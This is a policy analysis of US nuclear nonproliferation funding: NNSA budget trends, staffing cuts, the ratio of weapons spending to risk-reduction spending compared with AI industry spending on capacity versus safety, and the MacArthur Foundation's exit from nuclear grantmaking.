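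By then, the budget was already shrinking. In 2012 the administration had expected to spend $630 million on the initiative in FY2014, and the $424 million request was 33 percent below that plan. Obama's FY2013 request had also been low enough that Congress voted to add $35 million. Bunn and colleagues found that nuclear security budgets had been falling for years while the summits were still going on. In a passage quoted by the Center for Public Integrity (2014), they wrote that the cuts had gone on for most of the administration's "term in office".

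The FY2015 proposal caused the sharpest dispute. NNSA asked for $399 million less for nonproliferation and $534 million more for warheads (Jacobson, 2014, *Harvard Report Calls for Boost to Nonproliferation Spending*). Officials argued that the nonproliferation account needed less because the four-year effort had finished its main projects and the government was putting the mixed-oxide plant on standby.

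Bunn and colleagues replied that many of the cuts would slow unfinished work. Funding to remove nuclear material would fall by half, and the schedule for converting reactors would slip by another five years. At the planned pace, NNSA would not finish improving security at its target of 8,500 buildings with dangerous radioactive sources until after 2074. The administration had also rejected a more expensive plan to secure twice as much weapons-usable material between 2014 and 2016. That plan included 13 more reactor conversions by the end of 2016, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

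Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz told Congress that the cuts came from giving nuclear weapons programs a higher priority. According to an article by Culp, excerpted by Harvard's Belfer Center, Moniz and NNSA's acting head defended their budget, but the Pentagon appealed to the White House, which sided with the Pentagon. Moniz's testimony is the better evidence because he was the official who had to defend the cuts.

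Bunn and colleagues had reasons to favor a larger budget. Tobey had run NNSA's nonproliferation office under Bush, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for the research. But they conceded that they could not tell how much of the slowdown in removals and conversions came from the budget, and that the main constraint was often other countries' consent rather than American money. They also acknowledged that some progress would never appear in a US budget because other countries would pay for it, as Japan had agreed to do for hundreds of kilograms of its own material.

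Bunn and colleagues asked Congress to restore at least $100 million to nuclear security, about a quarter of the $399 million headline cut, along with increases elsewhere in the account. Their request suggests they did not see much of the cut as lost security work. The rise in spending that came with Obama's effort seems to have lasted only a few years, and it reversed well before the last summit.

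The account also stopped funding some work in Russia. In late 2014, Moscow refused most further help with protecting its nuclear material. Since FY2015, appropriations laws have barred the account from paying for certain activities in Russia, although the government can waive the ban.

### Ukraine and the growth of the core programs

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress gave NNSA $161.3 million in two FY2023 supplements of $35 million and $126.3 million. The total equaled 6.5 percent of the account's regular budget. NNSA improved physical and computer security at Ukrainian nuclear power plants, equipped the National Guard units that protect them, and gave border and emergency agencies radiation detectors. It also moved five disused radioactive sources from medical facilities into secure storage.

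In April 2024, the House and Senate versions of a further aid bill each included another $149 million. These supplements came on top of the annual appropriation, so they barely affected the regular budget figures. Global Material Security, which does much of this kind of work, received $533 million in FY2023, $524 million in FY2024, $492 million in FY2025 and $525 million in FY2026.

The regular account fell by $185 million in FY2025, with $168 million of the decrease in Material Management and Minimization. The Department of Energy had said in its request for that year that this program needed less money, and Nikitin does not suggest that the decrease was related to Ukraine.

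The core programs had grown much more between FY2020 and FY2023, when their funding rose by $516 million. That was 35 percent in current dollars and about 15 percent after inflation. Research received almost half of the new money, and the other three programs each gained between $90 million and $101 million. The war may have contributed, since Congress passed the regular FY2023 budget ten months after the invasion. But much of the increase went to long-running research on detecting foreign weapons programs and nuclear explosions rather than to an emergency program.

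By FY2025, inflation and cuts had undone the increase. The core programs had slightly less buying power than in FY2020, although their budget was $345 million higher in current dollars.

### What the flat FY2027 request conceals

The administration requested $2.390 billion for FY2027. This is 1 percent more than the total Congress provided for FY2026, but about 1 percent less than the $2.416 billion that the FY2026 programs had. The FY2026 total is lower than the sum of its programs because Congress deducted $49 million that NNSA had left over from earlier years.

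The changes within the account are much larger. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of Energy.

| Program | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change from FY2026 | FY2031 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material Management and Minimization | 328 | 328 | 266 | −19% | 277 |
| Global Material Security | 492 | 525 | 391 | −26% | 423 |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 227 | 212 | 214 | +1% | 243 |
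| Research and development | 778 | 809 | 819 | +1% | 887 |
| Construction | 40 | 10 | 0 | −100% | 0 |
| All nonproliferation programs | 1,865 | 1,884 | 1,690 | −10% | 1,829 |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | 531 | 531 | 686 | +29% | 742 |

Part of the 10 percent cut to nonproliferation comes from the end of plutonium disposal. NNSA is transferring a plutonium-processing operation at Los Alamos to its weapons programs, and it no longer needs the construction money. Excluding plutonium work, the nonproliferation programs would still lose about $116 million, or 7 percent. But NNSA wants 83 percent more for removing nuclear material from other countries, partly to send Norway a mobile system that will dilute the country's remaining highly enriched uranium.

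Global Material Security would lose $135 million, with cuts of 25 to 29 percent in each of its three parts: protecting foreign nuclear sites, securing radioactive sources, and detecting smuggling. For the first two, NNSA points to the extra money Congress provided for FY2026, which will pay for projects that run into FY2027. NNSA says the lower request is enough for all the priority work planned for that year.

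This explanation is plausible for a single year, and the account allows it because the money stays available until NNSA spends it. But the request is also 21 percent below the program's FY2025 budget, so FY2026 was not simply an unusual peak. NNSA's projections also show no recovery after the extra money runs out. They put Global Material Security at $398 million in FY2028 and $423 million in FY2031, which is still about a fifth less than in FY2026 before adjusting for inflation. Most of the projections seem to be the FY2027 figures with 2 percent added each year, so they may be a poor guide to what NNSA will eventually request.

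NNSA also describes lasting changes to the program. It wants foreign partners to share more of the cost and to take over equipment and training sooner. It has moved away from large radiation monitors at official border crossings toward equipment for police operations elsewhere, which typically costs a fifth as much. Most seizures happen away from official crossings, so this change could save money without making smuggling easier. The program's work on radioactive sources has become largely domestic, and 600 of the 700 unwanted sources it plans to remove in FY2027 are in the United States.

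Nearly all of the increase for counterterrorism and incident response would go to its counterterrorism and counterproliferation branch, whose budget would rise from $498 million to $651 million. The branch's priorities include training and equipping the emergency teams, assessing designs for improvised nuclear bombs, and tracing the origin of nuclear material. It also tests advanced AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

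The request therefore shifts money from securing material abroad toward finding and responding to threats. But NNSA itself argues, in its case for Global Material Security, that stopping material at its source "greatly reduces the investments needed to combat these threats at home". If NNSA is right, the cuts could make finding and responding to threats more expensive later. This effect would be hard to see in the budget, because there is no record of which program prevented an attack that never happened.

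### Congress and the FY2027 budget

A House appropriations bill reported on 20 May 2026 would cut the account further, to $2.085 billion, 12 percent less than the FY2026 budget. In current dollars, that would be lower than in any year since FY2019.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee justified the reductions as a way to reduce other countries' long-term dependence on the United States and to focus Global Material Security on the work with the greatest effect on national security. Neither reason is that the risk of nuclear theft has fallen. The complaint about dependence resembles the old objection that Nunn-Lugar was foreign aid, and NNSA has partly accepted the complaint by asking partners to pay more. The cut would save money without weakening security only if those partners can and will pay, and countries with badly protected material may be among the least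 able to.

The proposal would also break with what Congress has often done. Congress gave the account more than the President requested in FY2024, and gave several of its programs more than requested in FY2026. At hearings in April 2026, some members of the Senate appropriations subcommittee asked NNSA about cuts to nonproliferation funding and staff. By 14 July no Senate spending bill had followed, and Congress had enacted neither the authorization nor the appropriation.

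### Fewer federal staff

The account's budget also leaves out the cost of the federal employees who supervise NNSA's work, who are paid mainly from a separate appropriation for salaries and expenses. In October 2026, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* found that the agency's federal workforce had fallen by 236 people, or 11.9 percent, between its peak of 1,991 early in FY2025 and the second quarter of FY2026. NNSA had hired very few people, and many employees had retired or resigned. In response to presidential directives in 2025, it had also halted the workforce planning it had promised the year before.

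*The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), an article on the anonymously written blog Bureaucracy Times, gives further figures from GAO's report. During four quarters of limited hiring, 256 employees left and 35 arrived, although the government-wide hiring freeze exempted national security positions. Of those who left, 112 took the government's offer of paid leave before resigning or retiring. GAO's figures include no layoffs. Staffing in jobs that NNSA considers critical to its mission fell by 13.6 percent.

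NNSA officials told GAO that staff losses had forced them to scale back some oversight, including oversight of nuclear material security. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) also reported this finding. At one field office, which GAO did not name, security oversight staff shrank by about 40 percent, according to Bureaucracy Times. Field offices supervise the contractors who run NNSA's laboratories and plants in the United States, so the finding concerns bomb material at domestic sites. It does not show that NNSA has weakened its programs abroad or that any American site has become insecure.

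NNSA's staff shortage predates the 2025 cuts. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that the agency struggled to recruit and keep staff when about 1,800 federal employees oversaw more than 55,000 contractors. By 2026, 1,755 employees oversaw about 70,000 contractors, raising the average from roughly 31 contractors per employee to 40. NNSA officials hope that technology, including AI, will make up for some of the losses, but they told GAO that staff expertise and the rules for classified work limit its use.

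NNSA's funding for salaries and expenses rose to $525 million in FY2026, even as its workforce shrank. For FY2027 it requested $577 million, enough for the equivalent of 1,992 full-time employees, which would return the workforce to about its previous peak. The armed services committees of both chambers approved that amount, but House appropriators proposed staying at $525 million.

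## Weapons spending against risk-reduction spending, and the parallel with AI companies

NNSA spends far more on US warheads than on nonproliferation. In FY2025 it received about $8 for Weapons Activities for every dollar in the nonproliferation (DNN) account, and the FY2027 request would raise that to more than $11. Similarly, AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing and, as far as outsiders can tell, much less on safety.

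### The ratio within NNSA

The table uses NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and gives sums in millions of current dollars.

| Fiscal year | Weapons Activities | DNN account | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 19,293 | 2,396 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 2026 | 20,378 | 2,367 | 8.6 to 1 |
| 2026, with the reconciliation law | 24,263 | 2,367 | 10.3 to 1 |
| 2027 (request) | 27,441 | 2,390 | 11.5 to 1 |
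| 2031 (projection) | 29,694 | 2,587 | 11.5 to 1 |

The 2025 reconciliation law, a tax and spending law that Congress passed outside the annual appropriations, gave NNSA $3.885 billion, all of it for Weapons Activities. NNSA plans to commit most of the money in FY2026, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the law provides it through FY2029, so counting it all in FY2026 slightly overstates that year's ratio.

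The FY2027 request is 35 percent above the regular FY2026 appropriation but only 13 percent above the FY2026 total that includes reconciliation money. Even the smaller increase, about $3.2 billion, is more than the whole nonproliferation account.

Without the DNN account's counterterrorism and emergency-response money, the ratio is 10.8 to 1 in FY2026 and 16.2 to 1 in the FY2027 request.

However, some Weapons Activities money reduces risk. The request includes $1.31 billion for security at NNSA's own sites and $91 million for dismantling warheads and handling their parts. Counting both sums as risk reduction instead would lower the FY2027 ratio from 11.5 to about 6.9. This is generous to NNSA, because some of the security spending is needed only because the United States makes warheads, and the dismantlement program also recovers parts for existing weapons.

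Nearly half of the requested increase is for production. NNSA wants to make at least 80 plutonium cores for warheads a year, as close to 2030 as possible. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reported that plutonium production and related facilities would cost $4.9 billion in FY2027, over 20 percent more than the Biden administration had expected. The $4.9 billion is about twice the nonproliferation account. NNSA is also running seven warhead programs at once. According to *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, NNSA wants another $99.8 million to study new designs, probably including one for attacking underground bunkers.

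House appropriators offered less than the request for weapons too, at $22.07 billion, which would make the ratio 10.6 to 1. They pointed out that NNSA still had $2.61 billion in uncommitted weapons money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bill until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

### Adding missiles, submarines and bombers

The Pentagon pays for the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry NNSA's warheads. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that the Defense and Energy departments' plans would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. Submarines account for $228 billion, land-based missiles for $140 billion and bombers for $65 billion. The total also includes $129 billion for possible overruns, based on past overruns in similar programs.

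For 2025, CBO (2025) counted $65.9 billion for nuclear weapons, of which $44.8 billion was for the Pentagon and $21.0 billion for the Department of Energy. The ratio of that total to the year's nonproliferation account is about 27 to 1, more than three times the ratio within NNSA. CBO excludes the cost of halting proliferation, so the two figures do not overlap. It also excludes missile defense and the cleanup of old weapons plants, and counting those as nuclear weapons spending would raise the ratio.

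The gap is wider in the latest request. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* adds $71 billion for the Pentagon to $27.4 billion for the Department of Energy, for a total of about $98 billion. That is 41 times the nonproliferation request. Including the Pentagon's $221 million for cooperative threat reduction in risk-reduction spending lowers the ratio only to about 38 to 1. The $98 billion may cover more than CBO's figure does. For example, CBO counts only part of the cost of bombers, which also carry conventional weapons.

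All these ratios depend on whether early-warning and command systems count as weapons spending or risk reduction. They cost $14.1 billion in 2025 and help operators rule out false alarms, which makes an accidental war less likely. If all of that money counted as risk reduction, the 2025 ratio would fall from 27:1 to about 3:1. That would overstate risk-reduction spending, since the same systems also transmit launch orders, but counting all of it as weapons spending somewhat understates it.

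The cost of nuclear forces has grown quickly. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* estimated the ten-year total at $494 billion, a little over half the 2025 estimate. Part of the increase comes from inflation, and part comes from each new estimate covering later years, when more of the new weapons are in production. But individual programs have also become more expensive. Between 2020 and 2024, the Pentagon's estimate for Sentinel, the new land-based missile, rose from $78 billion to $141 billion in 2020 dollars. About $34 billion of that increase came too late for CBO to include. Planned budgets for nuclear forces made up 7.4 percent of US defense funding in 2025, up from 3.9 percent in 2014, and CBO expects the share to peak at 9.1 percent in 2031.

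### What AI companies spend on building and on safety

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on computing for AI and cloud services. That is about $2.3 billion a day, close to the nonproliferation account's budget for a year. The total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a tally of the companies' earnings reports. The companies' forecasts for all of 2026 were:

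| Company | Capital spending in 2026, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| Total | 720–740 |

The companies have also signaled higher spending for 2027, which Fitzgerald expects to reach a trillion dollars.

These totals cover more than building new AI models. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's capital spending in the third quarter, and cloud data centers also run ordinary software for paying customers. The totals also leave out developers that mainly rent their computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's computing commitments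 at roughly $800 billion, presumably by counting more kinds of contract. Adding either figure to the table would count some money twice, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic.

Much less is public about AI companies' safety spending. The clearest figure comes from Anthropic and covers about a week. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing it devoted to AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. The rest of that research and development used about 16 times as much. The FY2027 ratio of weapons to nonproliferation programs is also about 16 to 1, but the two ratios measure different things. Anthropic's figure leaves out salaries and computing that serves customers, and it depends on what the company classes as safety work.

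The 6 percent also can't be converted into an industry total. Applying it to the four companies' capital spending would imply about $44 billion a year for safety, but none of the four is Anthropic, and much of their computing is unrelated to research.

Private AI safety funding may pass $1 billion in 2026. The $720–740 billion is more than 700 times that amount, but this comparison leaves out what companies themselves spend on safety. The equivalent nuclear ratio is even higher. The $98 billion request for nuclear forces is about 2,000 times Toma's estimate of yearly private giving on nuclear issues, though this leaves out government spending on nonproliferation.

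### Whether the larger sum buys safety

Supporters of nuclear weapons spending can object that these ratios count much of the risk-reduction money as weapons spending. A rival that expects retaliation has strong reason not to attack. Reliable warheads, and submarines that can survive a first strike, may therefore prevent nuclear war more directly than any inspection program. Allies that trust American protection also have less reason to build their own bombs. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was rebuilding its weapons complex "on a timeline that influences adversaries' decisions". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason for more defense spending, including on strategic forces.

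The timing also reflects the age of current US nuclear forces, which are reaching the end of their service lives. Some missiles, submarines or aircraft may not last through another extension. A government that wants to keep any deterrent would have to replace much of this equipment even if no rival were expanding its forces.

Deterrence is a good argument for having a reliable force, but not for every increase in its cost. Sentinel's estimated cost rose by 81 percent while the planned number of missiles stayed at 659. Most of the recent cost growth came from silos, launch centers and the changeover from the old missiles, so the increase does not buy 81 percent more deterrence. New weapons can also prompt rivals to build more of their own. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence for any particular budget, because it could be due to successful deterrence, good luck or both.

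The threat of retaliation also does little to deter thieves and smugglers, who have no territory to defend, and it cannot stop a leader from misreading a false alarm. NNSA's budget request lists nonproliferation and counterterrorism among the country's tools of deterrence, which would make deterrence a reason to fund nonproliferation as well as weapons. The proposed $194 million cut to nonproliferation programs is less than 3 percent of the $7.06 billion increase for weapons. NNSA could use part of that increase to cancel the cut and still give Weapons Activities about 34 percent more than its regular FY2026 appropriation.

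AI companies can make a similar argument. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable models, and safety methods that work on weaker models may fail on them. Researchers therefore need access to the most capable models, which someone has to pay to build. A developer that cares about safety may also do more good by staying at the front of the field than by leaving that position to less careful competitors.

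Safety researchers do need access to such models, but they do not all have to work for the companies that build them. Developers can let government institutes and outside researchers test the models. More spending on AI also makes the dangers that safety research is meant to address arrive sooner, so the benefit depends on how much of the money pays for safety work and whether that work keeps up. In the same July period, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of its research computing, twice the share for safety, though the two categories may overlap.

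The companies' own statements also raise doubts about the current pace. In June 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had called for a global slowdown in frontier AI development. Within the same two weeks, both released new flagship models and filed to go public. A company can want everyone to slow down and still see no benefit in slowing down alone, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy. But calling for a slowdown is hard to reconcile with the claim that the present rate of spending is best for safety.

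On balance, the objection is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. If deterrence theory is right, an arsenal makes an attack less likely just by existing. A more capable AI model may help defenders in some ways, but making the model safe takes further research, which a company can underfund.

### Where the parallel breaks

Congress funds NNSA's Weapons Activities and nonproliferation accounts in the same annual spending bill, so lawmakers can move money between them, and the ratio reflects a public choice. No single body sets the ratio for AI, because company boards decide how much to build, while companies, donors and governments separately decide how much to spend on safety. Congress could fund more AI safety research, but it could not take the money from Amazon's construction budget.

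AI companies also expect to recover their spending from customers, whereas NNSA's contractors are paid by the government and there is no market for warheads. Investors can therefore restrain AI spending, and the nuclear complex has no equivalent check. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that shares in Google's parent company fell almost 13 percent in a day in October 2026, after results that combined heavy capital spending with disappointing earnings. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its capital spending, had swung from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion in a year. AI spending could fall quickly if revenue disappoints, while NNSA already projects a larger weapons budget every year through FY2031. The prospect of sales also gives AI companies a reason to fund some kinds of safety work, because customers do not want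 unreliable products.

Warhead designs are secret, but the budget shows that the B61-13 bomb would receive $46.4 million in FY2027. Much of the spending behind AI products is private, even though the products are on public sale. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing did not reveal how much the company paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or how much it earned through each of them. Outsiders can therefore calculate the ratio of nuclear weapons spending to risk-reduction spending to a decimal place, but can only guess at a similar ratio for AI.

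The two cases are most alike in how competition drives spending. The nuclear budget responds partly to rival states, and AI spending responds to rival companies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warned in its filing that it would lose to competitors unless it used AI to speed up its own research, and treated any slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together. Rival states can limit their arsenals only by agreement, because no government has authority over them. American AI companies all answer to the same government, which could require them to slow down or spend more on safety, but could not impose the same rules on developers in China.

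## The MacArthur Foundation's exit and the fall in private nuclear-risk funding

Several of the groups that have urged Congress to cancel Sentinel and other new nuclear weapons relied for years on funding from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur and Carnegie Corporation of New York were the two largest private donors to nuclear risk reduction until MacArthur made its last nuclear grants in 2022. The field lost roughly $15 million to $20 million a year, probably a third to a half of its foundation funding. Newer donors have replaced only part of that money.

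### Foundation money since the 1980s

In the early 1980s, fear of nuclear war led to the nuclear freeze movement, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker devoted to the issue, started in California in 1981. Carnegie opened its program in 1983 and MacArthur followed in 1984. The freeze movement was already large by then, but the two foundations helped sustain the wider cause after the marches ended. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon describes a community of academics, activists and specialist research groups that depended on this money and pressed for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals before President Reagan took up the goal. Foundation grants also paid for the study behind Nunn-Lugar.

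MacArthur and Carnegie kept funding nuclear work long after the Cold War. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its nuclear giving in the three decades before 2015 at $460 million, or about $15 million a year. *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (Longley, 2020) reports that Carnegie had spent about $250 million over nearly four decades. If these foundations had cared mainly about new risks, they would probably have left the field in the 1990s.

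Among other donors, the W. Alton Jones Foundation dissolved, and the Ford and Hewlett foundations ended or reduced their nuclear giving. In 2018 Stephen Del Rosso, a director at Carnegie, told The Nation that there had been a "retraction of funding" for work on war and peace over the previous 20 years. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy*, a review from the 2010s, estimated that large US foundations gave about $30 million a year to nuclear weapons work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, had a budget of $17 million to $18 million a year and got most of it from sources other than these foundations, so foundation totals leave out a good deal of private money.

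### The bet on ending production of bomb material

When Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014, the foundation had 18 programs. She closed most of them and put the money into four "Big Bets", large programs with an end date that aimed at transformative change: nuclear risk, climate change, criminal justice and Nigeria.

In December 2015, the board approved a nuclear strategy that aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium usable in weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) sets out the expected steps. Grantees would develop policy proposals, bring officials and experts from rival countries together, and train new specialists. Their work would help stabilize the treaties and institutions that restrain nuclear weapons by 2025. Governments would then negotiate an agreement by 2030 that would end production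 and eliminate the stocks.

From October 2014 to June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations, or about $17.5 million a year. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the board increased spending on protecting existing treaties but kept the original goals.

Gienapp and colleagues at ORS Impact, a Seattle consultancy that MacArthur had hired to evaluate the program, found good evidence for the early steps. Grantees had produced credible proposals, kept unofficial talks going, and contributed to decisions in the United States, Japan and Finland. One was the decision to close the mixed-oxide fuel plant in South Carolina. The closure is a doubtful success for the strategy, since the plant was meant to dispose of weapons plutonium and its rising cost was already a strong reason to close it.

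The later steps had not happened. The United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights. Talks on a treaty to stop production of bomb material had stalled. Grantees had little influence on senior officials in the Trump administration. Gienapp and colleagues concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" to a stable set of treaties and institutions by 2025, unless outside conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy and grants. They thought the 2030 agreement was even less likely.

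They did not recommend leaving the field. They listed opportunities for further work, including surplus American and Russian material, Japan's plutonium, and safeguards for new types of reactors.

### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop its nuclear grants and told grantees in February 2021. Most people outside the field learned of it that July from Bender's (2021) Politico article, *'A big blow'*. In a reflection on that year, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the program, gave the same reason as the review, that they "did not see a line of sight" to the strategy's goals in the time available.

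The MacArthur Foundation set aside about $30 million for a last round of grants, which it called the capstone. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), the largest share, $12.8 million, went to flexible support for ten established organizations while they looked for other donors. Another $5.5 million went to bringing new people into the field, $4.3 million to research challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence, and $3.1 million to the security risks of expanding nuclear power. The foundation made its final grant decisions in June 2022 and planned its last payments for the end of 2023, with all projects finishing by mid-2024.

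Events in 2021 and 2022 did not change MacArthur's decision to leave the field. Early in 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years, which removed one of the dangers that Gienapp and colleagues had listed. A year later, four months before MacArthur made its final grants, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After the invasion, Kalionzes and Schlater of MacArthur's staff wrote that reducing nuclear risk was "an existential issue" that would outlast the program.

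Many grantees thought the stated reason was incomplete. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the board had not moved its money to other nuclear work with better prospects. This is the strongest criticism of the decision, because slow progress toward a ban on producing bomb material was a good reason to drop that goal but a weaker reason to stop funding crisis talks, arms control research and training.

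Other facts help explain why MacArthur left altogether. The Big Bets were always meant to end, though the nuclear program ended earlier than planned. The other three were due to close between 2024 and 2026. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch as president in 2019, said that a foundation which never ends programs "won't be able to change with the times". By the time of the decision, the nuclear program had lost both the president who had chosen it and Emma Belcher, who had run it for nearly a decade before leaving in 2020 to lead Ploughshares. Krepon points out that a rising stock market had greatly increased MacArthur's assets, so lack of money was not the cause.

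MacArthur's exit fits better with new leadership that wanted different programs and measurable results than with the novelty explanation. Krepon's own explanation, that "fashions change in grant making", is close to the novelty explanation, but MacArthur did not leave nuclear risk for a newer one. Bender reported that the money would probably go to the foundation's other work, from climate change to education and public health, and Krepon mentions homelessness, all of them familiar problems.

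### What the critics said

Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, called MacArthur's exit "a big blow for the field" and said the threat of nuclear use was growing. Robert Gallucci, a former MacArthur president who had negotiated with North Korea for the US government, called the decision "unwise and profoundly regrettable". *'A big blow'* (Tierney, 2021), a fundraising letter from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, called it "misguided and short-sighted".

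Most of these critics had received MacArthur's money, so they had an interest in the outcome. Rohlfing's objection is somewhat more convincing because MacArthur's grants were only a small part of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's budget.

Krepon objected to how MacArthur had measured success, arguing that the best results in this field are events that do not happen and that each year without a nuclear detonation in war should count in the grantees' favor. The first point is right and applies to any work on preventing rare disasters, but counting years without a detonation would make almost any program look successful until one occurred, whatever its grantees had done. MacArthur's test was likely to make even useful programs look like failures. Daryl Kimball, who leads the Arms Control Association, pointed out that experts had been trying to end the production of bomb material since the 1960s,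 so five to ten years was never likely to be enough.

Matthew Bunn of Harvard credited nongovernmental experts with influencing the US program that removed highly enriched uranium from vulnerable reactors, and argued that the Senate might not have ratified New START in 2010 without groups that MacArthur funded. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because officials rarely say who changed their minds. If Bunn is right about either, MacArthur's earlier, less ambitious grants achieved more than its Big Bet.

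### How much money the field lost

Published estimates of the loss differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

Toma, who directed the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, estimated that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the $47 million in private nuclear funding each year, or 32 percent. Bunn told Politico that MacArthur provided 40 to 55 percent of nongovernment funding for nuclear policy worldwide, and a figure of about 45 percent is common. The percentages differ partly because other accounts put MacArthur's giving at up to $20 million a year, and partly because estimates of total funding vary. For example, $17.5 million is 37 percent of $47 million but 58 percent of GiveWell's total of $30 million.

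Toma forecast a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after MacArthur's exit, assuming that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, would soon give around $10 million a year. The often-repeated claim that the exit cut the field's funding from about $50 million to $30 million a year is based on the gross loss, before any new money. That claim comes from rounding Toma's total up and subtracting the highest estimate of MacArthur's giving.

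The forecast was wrong. Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants, but much of the expected money was to come from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Longview had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear work in 2023. Open Philanthropy contributed $500,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that financed much of its giving.

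### The funding index and its faults

The series with the steepest apparent fall drops by two-thirds, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, on the forecasting site Manifold, quotes these figures from an online map of grants that Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group maintain.

The same two organizations also publish the Peace and Security Funding Index, an annual report on foundation giving. Its totals are quite different. The table compares them in millions of current dollars.

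| Year | Index (foundations) | Map figures quoted by Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 29.8 | – |
| 2016 | – | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 48.1 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 37 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | – | 49.8 |
| 2020 | – | 33.5 |
| 2021 | – | 27.2 |

Between 2017 and 2018, the map's total rose by 15 percent while the index's total fell by 23 percent, most likely because only the map includes grants from the US government. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group describe the index as covering institutional donors such as private foundations and public charities. Manifold calls the whole series "philanthropic", which is probably a mistake for at least the peak years.

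Another figure from the map supports this explanation. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (Fuhrmann and Toma, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022) reported that nuclear issues received less than 1 percent of the peace and security funding on the map in 2021. If nuclear funding was about $27 million, the map's total must have been above $2.7 billion. The index's total for peace and security was only $435 million in 2017, with 11 percent going to nuclear issues, and about $240 million in 2018, with 15 percent going to them. Foundations could hardly have increased their peace and security giving more than tenfold in three years without anyone noticing.

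The low figures at the end of the series are also unreliable, because Candid's data for 2020 and 2021 were probably still incomplete when Manifold posed its question in 2022. MacArthur's exit cannot explain the low figures, because the foundation was still giving. Fuhrmann and Toma credited it with nearly 60 percent of private nuclear funding in 2021, the year it began awarding its capstone grants.

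Candid's rules for multi-year grants and for grants between foundations can distort the index's totals for a field this small, where Ploughshares both receives and makes grants. Many donors also describe their grants too vaguely to classify. In the first edition, Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group had to put most of the nearly 2,000 grants for 2013 into categories labeled "Other", so some general support for organizations that work on nuclear weapons probably didn't appear under nuclear issues.

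Even so, the index is the better guide to private giving. Its three totals average about $38 million a year, and MacArthur's $17.5 million would be 46 percent of that, close to the common estimate. Subtracting MacArthur's money from the 2017 and 2018 totals leaves roughly $20 million to $31 million a year. This is only a rough estimate, because the series ends before MacArthur stopped giving. The popular figure of $30 million after the exit therefore seems plausible but perhaps a little high.

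### What happened to the grantees

Small organizations lost a large share of their funding. In 2021 the Arms Control Association got $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur, and Tierney's center got $335,000 of about $1.2 million. Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, which Bunn directs, had relied on MacArthur for more than half of its funding.

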